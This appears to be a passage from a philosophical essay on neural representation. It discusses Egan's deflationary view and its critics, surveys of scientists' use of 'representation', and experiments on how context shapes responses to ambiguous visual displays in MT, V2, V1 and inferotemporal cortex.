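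Dennett's intentional stance works from behaviour and can ignore the mechanism, whereas Egan's theorist has to find internal states that cause the behaviour. Those states have their causal roles regardless of how anyone describes them.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the idea of representation lets scientists do before asking what property a representation has. Philosophers notice that neuroscientists explain things by mentioning representations and go straight to the second question. Richmond's answer to the first is that the idea lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, describe a pin that slides in a slot by referring to irregularities in the moon's motion. They take a relationship in the sky and check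 whether the gears follow it.

Neuroscientists can do the same with the fusiform face area (FFA), a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces. Certain arrangements of light and shade usually belong to a face, and this relationship is a good model of what the area does if the area's activity follows it. Richmond uses the term "methodological nominalism" for ignoring the supposed property of representation. He compares it to ecology, which explains a great deal about fish although biologists tend to agree that "fish" is not a proper biological category.

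Such modelling is not arbitrary. Activity in a rat's hippocampus correlates with both the rat's location and the direction it intends to turn. But it correlates with the intention only because rats drift to one side before turning, so location gives the better model. Richmond does not define representation by how well one thing models another, since one person's hippocampus would then represent everyone else's. The proposal leaves open why relationships in the world model a brain so well.

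### Whether a theory can leave content out

The first objection to Egan's division concerns how scientists find vehicles, the brain states that carry content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that nobody can identify vehicles just by looking at a brain. Experimenters guess that some activity represents a cue or a movement, test the guess, and revise both the content and their idea of the vehicle, perhaps switching from single cells to populations. If content is necessary for finding the vehicles, they argue, it belongs to the theory. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that experimenters need a variable that the activity correlates with, and that this variable helps to determine content but is not itself content. She adds that an idea can help someone discover a thing without being part of the finished explanation. This seems right about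 discovery, though it makes the disagreement partly about what to call the correlated variable.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, offers a case in which two kinds of cell compute the same function and scientists tell them apart by content. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported recordings from face-responsive cells in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell in effect multiplied the numbers by its own weights and added the products. If a face had only two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a cell with weights 4 and 0 would give 12, and a cell with weights 0 and 4 would give 8. Both cells compute a weighted sum, and Heemskerk argues that the weights explain nothing about recognising faces until one adds that the first cell deals with shape and the second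 with appearance.

Egan can accept all of this, because her ecological component already includes the fact that one cell varies with shape and the other with appearance. The case would count against her if it also showed that only one description of the shape was correct, for instance that it was the shape of the face and not of its image. Heemskerk limits content to what later brain areas can extract from the cells, which rules out some descriptions. He also argues that content need only be as precise as other scientific terms. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain extracts the same information.

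Some theories treat perception as a kind of statistical inference. Michael Rescorla objects that these theories identify perceptual states by what they estimate, such as the shape of an object, so content seems to be built into them. Egan replies that such theories do not yet specify any internal structures, and that one can ask whether content is essential to a mechanism only after someone has described the mechanism.

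### How scientists use the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested what researchers mean by "representation". They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. The main analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read four short accounts of a brain recording, illustrated with pictures and data. After each account they rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with six statements: that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it, and processed it.

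Three of the experiments gave different participants different versions of the account:

- In the first, either a single neuron or the whole FFA responded to faces. This made very little difference to the answers.
- In the second, a brain area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Participants agreed more with the six descriptions taken together when the area responded only to faces. For "represents" alone, the difference was clear among psychologists but not among neuroscientists.
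- In the third, participants learned only that the area's activity correlated with faces, or also saw that the area belonged to a larger network. Favela and Machery found no sign that this affected "represents".

In the fourth experiment, all participants read about a brain area that responds to faces and once responded to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the statement that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were more willing to call the response a mistake.

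In the first three experiments, scientists readily agreed that the brain responds to a stimulus, processes it and carries information about it. Their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered there instead of splitting into two camps. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority said yes.

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably imprecise. Some of the hesitation could instead be caution, because a scientist who thinks a representation must affect behaviour could not tell from a correlation whether the area contained one. The third experiment counts somewhat against this, since the network did not change the answers, but a diagram of a network does not show that other areas use the signal. A single response to a house could also be noise, and that would be a good reason not to call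 it a misrepresentation.

In an earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 researchers who had published on place cells or on finding patterns in brain scans, and asked for their intuitive definition of representation in their own words. Of the 102 who answered, all but one mentioned something neural and something in the environment, but they connected the two differently. Some said that neural activity points to a feature of the environment, and others that it carries information about the feature, encodes it, or maps it. Vilarroya thinks most would accept a minimal definition, on which neural activity represents something in the environment if it stands for that thing inside the brain.

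Vilarroya also draws some conditions for representation from the replies and the literature. The neural activity must be able to perform its function when the thing it stands for is absent, and that thing must matter to the animal. Without the second condition, a cell that fired only for objects lighter than 125 grams would represent that category even if weight never affected what the animal did. The agreement on "stands for" is less informative than it looks, because people can accept a general formula without knowing which cases it covers, as Favela and Machery's participants apparently did.

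### Reform, eliminate or sort

Favela and Machery think that scientists should either make the concept of representation more precise or stop using it, and they do not choose between the two. As an example of the harm vagueness can do, they cite a dispute about areas of the brain that control movement, which become active when people think about certain concepts. Some researchers regard this activity as part of how the brain represents the concept, and others regard it as a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle the dispute without saying what a representation is. One reason to drop the term is that neuroscientists can already describe much of what cells do without it, using the mathematics of changing systems.

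Richmond (2023) replied in a commentary that concepts can be useful without sorting things into kinds. Some engineers model traffic with the equations for fluids. If a survey asked them whether traffic is a fluid, they would answer hesitantly, but their answers would not show whether the equations help. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also deny that the concept of representation is defective, and see its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. Fluid models make testable predictions about traffic, so Richmond's comparison is fair only where talk of representation also leads to testable predictions.

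Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the first level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At the second, the information must also be useful for some goal or be in a form that other parts of the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. The levels serve different kinds of research, and Baker and colleagues do not treat the third as the only correct one.

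The FFA illustrates the difference. Suppose an electrical socket that looks like a face produces the same activity there as a real face. At the first level, the activity represents "a face or something like one", so the response is not an error. At the second, a researcher who assumes that the area's task is to find people can call the response to the socket a misrepresentation. At the third, the evidence comes from interventions. Electrical stimulation of the area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition more than other kinds of vision.

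The levels also explain why a brain would process signals even though processing cannot add information about the world. The retina already contains the information that distinguishes a cup from a shoe, but a simple weighted sum of cells' activity can extract it only in later areas such as inferotemporal cortex. Later stages can therefore represent more than earlier ones at the second level, although they carry no more information.

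This sorting helps researchers see when they disagree only about a word. It does not decide between Egan and her critics, because the second level depends on the researcher's assumptions about the task and the readout, much as Egan says, while the third depends on what the brain does. Baker and colleagues note that even at the third level, people still dispute what the frog's cells represent, although the cells clearly help to control snapping.

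### Why accurate states help

A realist holds that brain states have their contents whatever scientists say about them. In a book review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) raises the realist's main question, which is why the theorist's mapping succeeds. If content is only a gloss, it is also puzzling that animals with accurate states do better than those with inaccurate ones.

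Egan's answer relies on the ecological component. Suppose a person's hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a starting point and a cup is 25 centimetres to the right and 20 forward. The motor system subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, and the hand moves 15 centimetres to the right and 20 forward. If the person puts on glasses that shift the image 10 centimetres to the right, the brain goes into the state that normally occurs when the cup is 35 centimetres to the right, so the hand moves 25 to the right and misses by 10. This account explains both the success and the failure without saying that anything represents the cup. "Accurate" is then a convenient word for cases in which the state occurs in its normal circumstances.

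The difficulty is the word "normal". If it means "usual", Papineau's imaginary vervets, which mostly give the eagle call when they see clouds or aeroplanes, would be accurate when they look up at a cloud. But looking up benefits them only when there is an eagle, whatever a scientist wants to explain. So the facts about success seem to support "eagle" over "cloud". They give much weaker support for "eagle" over "large bird that attacks monkeys", and here Egan's claim that the choice depends on the scientist's purposes is more convincing.

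Orlandi similarly argues that uncertainty about exactly what a toad's cells represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that every answer is equally good. Egan partly agrees, since she requires a state's content to fit how the state connects with the world. Unlike realists such as Shea, however, she denies that those connections ever determine a single content independently of the theorist's interests.

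### The scientist's own thoughts

A physiologist who says that a cell represents flies is thinking about flies. If the content of that thought were also derived, an interpreter would have to supply it, and that interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

Egan's book extends the deflationary account to ordinary beliefs, and compares attributing a belief to measuring a temperature. A room at 20 °C has a real physical property, and people use a number to specify it, but there is no number in the room. Similarly, "she believes that it is raining" uses a sentence to pick out a real cause of her behaviour, without implying that her brain contains a sentence or has a special relation to the rain. The physiologist's brain state therefore exists, and leads the physiologist to write "fly", whether or not anybody describes that state.

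This means a thought can occur without an interpreter, but something may still be needed to make it about flies. Numbers do not get their properties from the people who use thermometers, whereas sentences seem to mean something only because people use them to express thoughts. Orlandi asks why "it is raining" picks out the state that makes people take precautions against rain, and not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist would say that the believer is related to a representation of the rain. Egan could point to the state's usual causes and effects, but she would then be relying on the same facts as the theories she rejects, while denying that they are enough to determine content.

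Dennett accepted that people are in the same position as the vending machine. On his view, human thoughts have no original content either, and they get their content from natural selection as the machine's states get theirs from its owners. This stops the regress, because natural selection does not think and so needs no interpreter. It also makes Dennett's view similar to Millikan's, which begins with what natural selection favoured.

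## How context settles what an ambiguous signal stands for

Different surfaces can send the same light to the eye. Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and lies in shade, where the light has a strength of 50. It sends light of strength 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the eye. A grey sheet that reflects 40 per cent and lies in full light of strength 100 also sends 0.4 × 100 = 40. A light receptor responds to both in the same way, yet people can usually tell white paper from grey.

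The laws of optics determine which image a scene will produce, but many scenes can produce the same image, so the image alone doesn't identify the scene. Vision scientists call this the inverse problem. Lee, Slezak and Shevell (2022), in *Ambiguity is a linking feature for interocular grouping*, give depth as a standard case. Each retina receives a flat projection of a three-dimensional world, so a small box nearby and a large one further away can produce the same outline.

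The surroundings usually help. Suppose that the two situations are equally likely beforehand, and that a shadow's edge is visible on the table four times as often when white paper lies in shade as when grey paper lies in full light. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the paper is white, given a visible edge, is

(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability of the evidence in that situation, then divides by the sum of these products. If grey sheets in full light were three times as common as white ones in shade, the priors would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the same edge would give white paper a probability of only 0.57. The light of strength 40 does not affect the result because both situations predict it equally well.

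### Perception as inference

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, thought that people see by drawing conclusions of this sort without noticing, and he called these conclusions unconscious inferences. In Bayesian accounts of perception, the brain does something close to the calculation above, with priors that come from evolution and experience. On these accounts, a state of the visual system is a hypothesis about hidden causes, the things in the world that produced the stimulation. If the paper is actually grey, the hypothesis that it is white paper in shade is reasonable but false.

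Predictive coding is one way a brain could do this. Higher areas send lower ones a prediction of their input, and the lower areas send back the difference between the prediction and what arrived. The hypothesis of white paper in shade predicts light of strength 40. If the strength is 30, the lower area sends up an error of −10 and the hypothesis changes, perhaps to white paper in deeper shade. If the strength is 40, the error is zero for both the white and grey hypotheses, so the brain needs other evidence, such as the shadow's edge, to favour one of them.

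These accounts explain how a brain could choose among hypotheses, but the hypotheses need to have contents already. A circuit does not have a thought about paper just because one group of its cells settles at 0.8 and another at 0.2. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) try to fill this gap in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* According to the free-energy principle, living things keep themselves within the range of states in which they can survive. A statistical boundary separates an organism's internal states from its surroundings, and the theory pairs the internal states with probabilities for what lies outside. Ramstead and colleagues start from Egan's view that only mathematical contents belong in a theory of the brain, but they argue that the mathematics here brings in aboutness, because the probabilities concern things beyond the boundary.

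On this view, called organism-centred fictionalism, an organism acts as if it had beliefs about the causes of its stimulation. However, the pairing of internal states with external ones depends on how they vary together. As with theories based on information, the statistics alone therefore do not favour saying that an internal state stands for a piece of paper rather than the light coming from it.

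### Purves and past success

The neuroscientist Dale Purves drew a different lesson from the inverse problem. If images cannot reveal the scenes behind them, he argued, the visual system cannot work by recovering those scenes. In his view, evolution and learning kept whichever responses to a pattern of light led to successful behaviour, and what people see when the pattern recurs reflects that history.

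In 2004 Zhiyong Yang and Purves applied this idea to how light or dark a patch looks. They used a large collection of natural images, with no information about the surfaces or their lighting, to work out how often a patch with particular surroundings was dimmer than a given value. The larger the share of patches in the same surroundings that are dimmer than a given patch, the lighter that patch should look. For example, a patch of strength 40 might be brighter than 90 per cent of patches in dark surroundings but only 30 per cent of those in bright surroundings (the numbers are invented). It should therefore look lighter on a dark background, as it does.

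Bayesian priors also come from the past, so the two views often predict the same thing. They differ over whether a person makes an error when the same patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. A Bayesian says the person has made a sensible but false estimate. Purves holds that the perception cannot be false, because it does not estimate the patch's physical properties.

This seems to go further than the argument allows. Treating a patch as white paper succeeded in the past partly because white paper was actually there. A follower of Millikan could accept all of Purves's statistics and still hold that the resulting state represents whatever made the behaviour succeed. The inverse problem gives a good reason to doubt that the brain calculates backwards from image to scene, but a state can be about a scene without resulting from such a calculation.

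An experiment could distinguish the two views by making success depend on something other than the truth. For example, people could spend weeks in a virtual room that rewards them for treating a particular grey paper as white. A Bayesian would expect the reward to change what they do with the paper but not how it looks, provided they could still learn its true colour. Purves's view seems to predict that the paper would gradually come to look lighter.

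### What context could do to a cell

Context could affect a visual cell by changing what its firing stands for. The same ten spikes might stand for white paper when a shadow's edge is visible and for grey paper when it is not. Alternatively, some cells might always stand for white paper and others for grey, and the shadow's edge would make the white-paper cells fire more. Context would then select among contents that the population could already carry.

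Bachmann (2025), in *Context‐Sensitive Conscious Interpretation and Layer‐5 Pyramidal Neurons in Multistable Perception*, proposes how selection could happen inside a single cell. Large cells in the fifth layer of the cortex receive sensory signals near the cell body, while their furthest branches, close to the brain's surface, receive signals mostly from higher areas. The sensory input determines which feature the cell stands for, regardless of context. The cell fires in bursts, which affect many other areas, only when both zones are active at once. Bachmann supports this model with a review of earlier findings and does not claim that single cells produce conscious experience.

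Some cells may respond only to the stimulus, regardless of context. To test this, experimenters need displays that stay the same while the viewer's interpretation changes.

### Which way a cylinder turns

One ambiguous display consists of dots on a flat screen, some drifting left and others right. People see a transparent cylinder turning, with one set of dots on its front surface and the other on its back. Nothing in the display determines which set is in front, so the cylinder occasionally seems to reverse direction. Adding binocular disparity removes the ambiguity.

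In 1998, physiologists at the California Institute of Technology reported recordings from 109 cells in the motion area MT. Two monkeys watched displays of a rotating cylinder for a second each, then glanced to one side to report which way the front surface was moving. When disparity made the depth definite, 68 of the cells responded significantly better to one arrangement, their preferred one, such as rightward motion in front and leftward motion behind. Of these 68 cells, 34 fired at different rates on trials where the display was identical but the monkey's report differed. Of those 34, 27 fired more when the monkey reported their preferred arrangement, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

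The monkeys could not have learned an answer for the flat cylinders, because the experimenters rewarded 80 per cent of those trials at random. Attention to the front surface does not explain the result well either. It would favour cells that preferred their direction at the front, but seven of nine cells that preferred their direction at the back fired more when the monkey reported seeing it there.

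These cells seem to have kept the preference they showed with real depth, which suggests that the interpretation changed which cells were active without changing what each represented. The experimenters proposed a circuit that could make this selection. MT has cells for rightward and leftward motion, each at near and far depths. Cells for opposite directions inhibit each other if they prefer the same depth and excite each other if they prefer different depths. A small increase in the activity of near-right cells therefore weakens the near-left cells and strengthens the far-left ones, until the near-right and far-left cells dominate. Von der Malsburg's networks also settle into mutually consistent interpretations.

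But half of the 68 cells showed no detectable link to the monkey's report, and the link between MT activity and perception is weaker for other ambiguous displays. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* (2022) concerns overlapping stripes that can look like one moving pattern or two, similar to those Thiele and Stoner used to test synchrony. MT activity hardly differed between the two reports until almost half a second after the stripes appeared, compared with about a quarter of a second for the cylinders, and even then the difference in activity was modest. The monkeys may have switched between interpretations during a trial, which would have hidden part of the effect.

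The correlation also does not show whether MT activity helps to determine the judgement. Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, stimulated 48 sites in MT in two monkeys with weak currents, on a random half of the trials. The cells at each site preferred a particular direction of motion at a particular depth. Stimulating a site whose cells preferred rightward motion in front made the monkey report anticlockwise rotation, as seen from above, more often. Stimulating another site in the same monkey, whose cells preferred rightward motion at the back, made it report clockwise rotation more often.

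The cells affected the judgement as though they stood for rightward motion at a certain depth. If the current had only added rightward motion, it would have strengthened the rightward dots on whichever surface they lay, and the reported rotation would not have changed consistently. Across the 48 sites, the median shift was 0.38 of the monkey's threshold, a measure of how much disparity it needed to judge the rotation reliably. The shift was significant at 31 sites, mostly in the predicted direction. The current also shifted judgements of cylinders with definite depth, so the cells' effect does not seem to depend on the display being ambiguous. This again suggests that the cells' content stays constant.

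A shifted report is not quite the same as a changed perception. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (2015) found that, in the same task, the size of the effect depended on the reward available. The strength of a cell's response is also a poor guide to its role, since *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* (Krug, Curnow and Parker, 2016) found that not every active cell contributes to the judgement.

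### Pictures that could be either of two things

Inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to complex objects, gives similar results with photographs. Liu and Jagadeesh (2008), in *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex*, made a series of pictures that changed gradually from one photograph into another. Two monkeys saw a picture for about a third of a second and then chose which of the two originals it resembled. The middle picture had no correct answer, and the experimenters rewarded choices about it at random. Even so, the monkeys' choices were not random, and they classified the same middle picture differently on different days.

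For each cell, Liu and Jagadeesh compared the response to the middle picture with the responses to the two originals:

similarity = (middle − less effective) / (more effective − less effective)

If a cell fired 30 spikes a second for one original, 10 for the other and 25 for the middle picture, its similarity score would be 0.75. The scores tended to be higher in sessions when the monkey mostly classified the middle picture as the original the cell preferred. The match between scores and choices improved during a session, although the choices did not change, which suggests that the interpretation shaped the responses at least as much as the responses shaped it. The comparison is mostly between different cells recorded on different days. The monkey was also about to make a choice each time, so part of the effect could reflect the choice.

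When a face appears to one eye and an object such as a taco to the other, people see the two alternate instead of a mixture. Some theorists explain this binocular rivalry as predictive coding with a prior that two objects cannot be in the same place. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, tracked which picture a monkey was seeing without requiring it to report anything. They added a small jumping dot to each picture and trained two monkeys to follow a dot with their eyes. A monkey generally sees only the dot that belongs to the picture it is seeing, so its eye movements show which picture that is. When six people did the task while also pressing buttons to report what they saw, their eye movements matched their reports 93 per cent of the time on average.

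The experimenters recorded from two patches of inferotemporal cortex that respond to faces. In the first, 57 per cent of 348 cells changed their firing with what the monkey saw, in the direction expected from their responses to a face or object alone. In the second, which receives signals from the first, 73 per cent of 210 cells did so.

Hesse and Tsao then showed one eye a picture, A, and the other eye either B or C. When the monkey saw A, a decoder could still distinguish whether the unseen picture was B or C from the cells' activity, with 74 per cent accuracy (chance was 50 per cent). Accuracy was 88 per cent when the monkey saw B or C. The cells that best distinguished B from C when the monkey saw them also tended to do so when it did not, so there were not separate groups of cells for seen and unseen pictures.

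This result supports selection, since the population carried information about both pictures while the monkey saw only one. But it rules out a simple version in which every cell for the rejected interpretation falls silent. A Bayesian might say that the population still represented the less probable hypothesis. The remaining activity could equally be an unfinished response to the stimulus in the other eye, and the decoder's success doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

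Unlike monkeys, people can describe what they see. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys, 2025) reports recordings from an area that responds to shapes in four patients undergoing neurosurgical treatment. A picture that suddenly appears to one eye can hide a picture already in front of the other. One cell fired strongly when a face hid a picture of a place and stopped when the place hid the face, though both pictures were present each time. The population as a whole mostly followed what the patients saw, but some cells did not. During binocular rivalry, when perception alternates between different pictures shown to the two eyes, a decoder applied to the recordings began to indicate the new picture about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported a change. Some of that gap is presumably the time people take to notice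 and report the change.

Context does not always determine how people see an ambiguous display. Lee, Slezak and Shevell showed five people up to eight discs around a central cross. Each ambiguous disc was red to one eye and green to the other, and the colours swapped between the eyes several times a second, so people saw the disc as red for a while and then as green. The ambiguous discs tended to appear the same colour as one another. When some discs had a definite colour, the ambiguous ones did not tend to take it on, and four of the five people saw all the discs match for a significantly smaller share of the time than when every disc was ambiguous.

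On a simple Bayesian account, a definite red disc should make red more probable for its neighbours. A Bayesian could answer that one disc's colour is no evidence about another's, but would then have to explain why the ambiguous discs matched each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that these discs are linked because they are ambiguous.

### Which side an edge belongs to

The border between a bright and a dark region can be the edge of a bright object in front of a dark background or of a dark object in front of a bright one. Many cells in V2, the visual area next to V1, respond differently depending on which side the object is on, as von der Heydt (2015) describes in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*. One such cell fired strongly when its small receptive field lay on the right-hand edge of a square, with the square to its left. It hardly fired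 on the left-hand edge, even though its receptive field had the same contents in both cases. Reversing the colours did not change its preferred side. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (2010) reports that 18 per cent of cells in V1 and 59 per cent in V2 respond selectively to such borders.

To find out which parts of the surroundings mattered, von der Heydt's laboratory broke the outline of a square into four edge pieces and four corners. They kept one edge in the receptive field and showed the other seven pieces in every combination. In the cell they describe, most pieces on the preferred side increased the response and most pieces on the other side reduced it. When they removed the edge from the receptive field, the other pieces produced no response, so the context adjusted the cell's response to the edge but could not produce a response on its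 own.

A cell's preferred side does not seem to change, even after hundreds of different displays. Each edge therefore has two opposed groups of cells, one for a figure on each side, and the surroundings strengthen the response of one group and weaken that of the other. This is probably the clearest case in which context selects among existing contents. The signal can also be false. The cells normally signal that an isolated square is an object, but if the square is a hole with a surface behind it, the edge belongs to the surrounding surface.

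The V2 cells' activity changes when the apparent arrangement of objects does. A square's edges usually all seem to belong to it. If three more squares are added in the right pattern of light and dark, people see two crossed transparent bars, and one of the original square's edges now seems to belong to the other side. Rounding the corners makes people see four separate squares again. The cells' signal for which side the edge belongs to reversed with the crossed bars and switched back with the rounded corners. But the display changed each time, so the cells could have been responding to the corners and extra edges instead of to an interpretation.

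A further experiment used the same final display in every case. The experimenters showed a square on one side of an edge, then replaced it with two plain halves that met at that edge and gave no clue about ownership. For about a second, the cell kept firing strongly if the square had been on its preferred side, and weakly if it had been on the other. The signal also reappeared in a different cell when an eye movement brought the ambiguous edge into that cell's receptive field. The response therefore depended on something the brain had retained from the earlier display.

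Physiologists disagree about how this works. Von der Heydt proposes that higher areas contain grouping cells, which add up signals from edges that could form one object and then strengthen those signals. His laboratory found that pairs of V2 cells with consistent side preferences fired more synchronously when one object stimulated both, as the proposal predicts. The 2010 modelling paper instead produces side preferences with only upward signals, by subtracting the activity on one side of an edge from that on the other. A third possibility is connections within a single area, which *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* (2026) mentions alongside feedback. The persistence of the signal counts against a purely upward explanation, unless something else maintains it. The effect is not limited to simple shapes. *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex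 for Natural Scenes* (2016) reports that some V2 cells indicate the same side in photographs of natural scenes as they do for plain squares.

### Bars that are not there

When black circles with wedges cut out of them are suitably arranged, people see a white shape between the circles, with edges that aren't on the page. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, used such images to study V1 in mice. Two of the images produced an illusory diagonal bar, one tilted left and the other right. They made two more by joining the top half of one image to the bottom half of the other. The joined images contained the same pieces but produced no bar, so a cell that merely responded to one of the pieces would also respond to a joined image.

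About 4.3 per cent of the cells in the upper layers of V1 responded to one of the bar images and to neither of the joined ones. When the mice saw single real lines, these bar cells tended to prefer the tilt of their illusory bar. Other cells responded to individual pieces wherever they occurred. The experimenters also trained a decoder to distinguish the four images, then gave it V1 activity from images with real edges, each of which shared as many pixels with a bar image as with a joined one. The decoder classified the activity as the bar image 51 per cent of the time and as the joined image 22 per cent. This bias was absent in layer 4, which receives most of V1's input from the eyes. In the upper layers, it disappeared when the experimenters removed the bar cells from the decoder's input.

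The bar signal probably depends on higher areas, since the bar cells seem to receive more connections from them than the cells for single pieces do. *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports that some V1 cells in mice respond to illusory moving stripes, though later than to real ones. Silencing higher visual areas reduced these cells' responses to the illusory stripes but not to the real ones.

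Shin and colleagues then tested how the bar cells affect the rest of V1. In mice whose cells respond to light, they used a laser to activate about 18 bar cells at a time while the mice saw no image. A decoder trained on responses to the images identified the matching bar image about 40 per cent of the time from the activity of cells more than 50 micrometres from any target. Chance was 25 per cent, and the decoder scored 48 per cent when the mice saw the images. Activating a similar number of cells for single pieces did not have this effect within V1. In higher areas, activating the cells for single pieces had a slight effect and activating the bar cells had none.

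The bar cells seem able to spread an interpretation through V1 once they are active. But the decoder had to choose one of four images, with no option for "nothing there", and it chose a wrong one on most trials. The experimenters also did not test whether the mice saw a bar when the laser was on.

On a Bayesian account, a bar cell that fires for an illusory bar represents, falsely but sensibly, that there is a bar. On Purves's account, it fires because such arrangements of pieces have usually occurred with bars. A sceptic could say that the cell represents only the arrangement, so nothing it represents is false. But these cells respond best to real lines with the same tilt as the illusory bar, which makes the sceptic's reading less plausible because a single line does not contain the arrangement.

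### Experiments that would decide

To find out whether cells follow the stimulus or the interpretation, experimenters would need to record from V1, V2, MT and inferotemporal cortex at once while a monkey's perception changed and the display did not. The monkey should also not have to report what it sees. Hesse and Tsao's jumping dots make reports unnecessary for rivalry, but not for the cylinder, because there both eyes see the same image. For the cylinder, experimenters would need another involuntary sign of which surface the monkey sees in front.

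To tell whether context changes a signal's contents or selects among them, experimenters need to activate the same cells in different contexts. Krug and colleagues came close. Their currents shifted monkeys' judgements in the same direction at many disparities, but the monkeys always did the same task and always saw a cylinder. Changing the task would be a stronger test. For example, stimulating a site that prefers rightward motion in front might bias reports of the cylinder's rotation on one day and reports of a single surface's depth or direction on the next. If every bias fits the same content, the content is probably constant.

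In mice, the light-activated bar cells allow a more direct test. Mice that have learned to distinguish the tilts of real edges can also distinguish those of illusory ones, and the reverse, so an experimenter could train them to lick for one tilt and not the other. A laser could then activate the cells for one tilt while the mice viewed a blank screen, a joined image without a bar, or an image of the opposite bar. If this moved the mice towards the same answer in all three settings, the cells' activity would stand for the same thing in each. If the same activity favoured one tilt in some settings and the other tilt elsewhere, the surroundings would be changing what it stands for. If the laser didn't affect the mice's behaviour, the resemblance that the decoder detected in V1 would probably have little to do with what a mouse sees.

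## How to test whether the brain uses a signal

If activating the bar cells with a laser changed the timing of the mice's licks, that would be evidence that the mice use those cells' activity. Decoding can't provide this evidence, because an experimenter may decode signals the animal doesn't use, and a brain contains many signals that can be decoded. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 12 laboratories, published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a striped patch had appeared on, and the laboratory found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain. Churchland (2026) sees findings like this as a reason to reconsider what the areas of the cortex do, and doubts that labels such as "decision module" fit them.

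### What correlation with behaviour leaves open

Pohl and colleagues call a neural response functional if the brain uses the information it carries about a feature, meaning that later processes that need this information get it from that response. Their other three measures, sensitivity, specificity and invariance, concern only how the response relates to features of the world. The apple neuron is functional for ripeness if its firing helps determine whether the person eats the apple. The use can also be within the brain. When physiologists stimulated cells in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, cells in visual area V4 that respond to the same part of the visual field carried more information about the visual stimulus.

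A correlation between a neuron's firing and a person's choice does not prove that the brain uses the neuron's signal. Suppose a person eats an apple exactly when their apple neuron fires, which it does for 45 of 50 ripe apples and 10 of 50 unripe ones. A second neuron is just as reliable, but its errors are unrelated to the first neuron's and it has no effect on the choice. The person still eats 77 per cent of the apples that make the second neuron fire and only 28 per cent of the others, because the second neuron and the choice both depend on ripeness.

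Holding the stimulus fixed reveals the difference, because the person eats 90 per cent of the ripe apples whether or not the second neuron fires. So physiologists often compare trials with the same stimulus, as in the experiments with ambiguous cylinders. In another experiment, the firing of single V1 cells predicted better than chance which tilt a monkey would report, even when the picture had no tilt.

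Some bystanders still pass this test. A third neuron that received a copy of the first one's spikes and passed nothing on would predict all the person's choices, including the 15 mistakes. A choice can also influence a cell's firing. In 2020 Niklas Wilming and colleagues found that activity reflecting a person's choice fed back from motor areas to early visual areas. A V1 cell might therefore fire more because the animal is already leaning towards an answer. Pohl and colleagues conclude that observation alone can never rule out an unrecorded cell as the real cause.

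In 2017 Giuseppe Pica, Stefano Panzeri and colleagues proposed a statistic called intersection information, which measures how much of the information about the stimulus in a neural response also appears in the choice. For example, a cell's spike count might reveal whether an apple is ripe, and the time of its first spike might reveal whether the person is hungry. Half the apples are ripe, the person is hungry half the time, and hunger alone determines whether they eat. The cell's response carries 1 bit about ripeness and 1 bit about the choice, but the two bits are independent. Intersection information cannot exceed the information shared by any two of stimulus, response and choice. Ripeness and choice share none, so the intersection information is zero. Intersection information is a better guide than either correlation alone, but the neuron with the copied spikes would score as high as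 the original. Telling the two neurons apart requires interfering with them.

### Stimulating and silencing MT

MT cells with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a weak current excites mostly cells that prefer similar directions. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used this arrangement in a 1990 experiment. Their monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest jumped about at random. The shared motion was either in the direction preferred by the cells near an electrode or in the opposite direction, and the monkey reported which by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, a weak current excited those cells while the dots moved.

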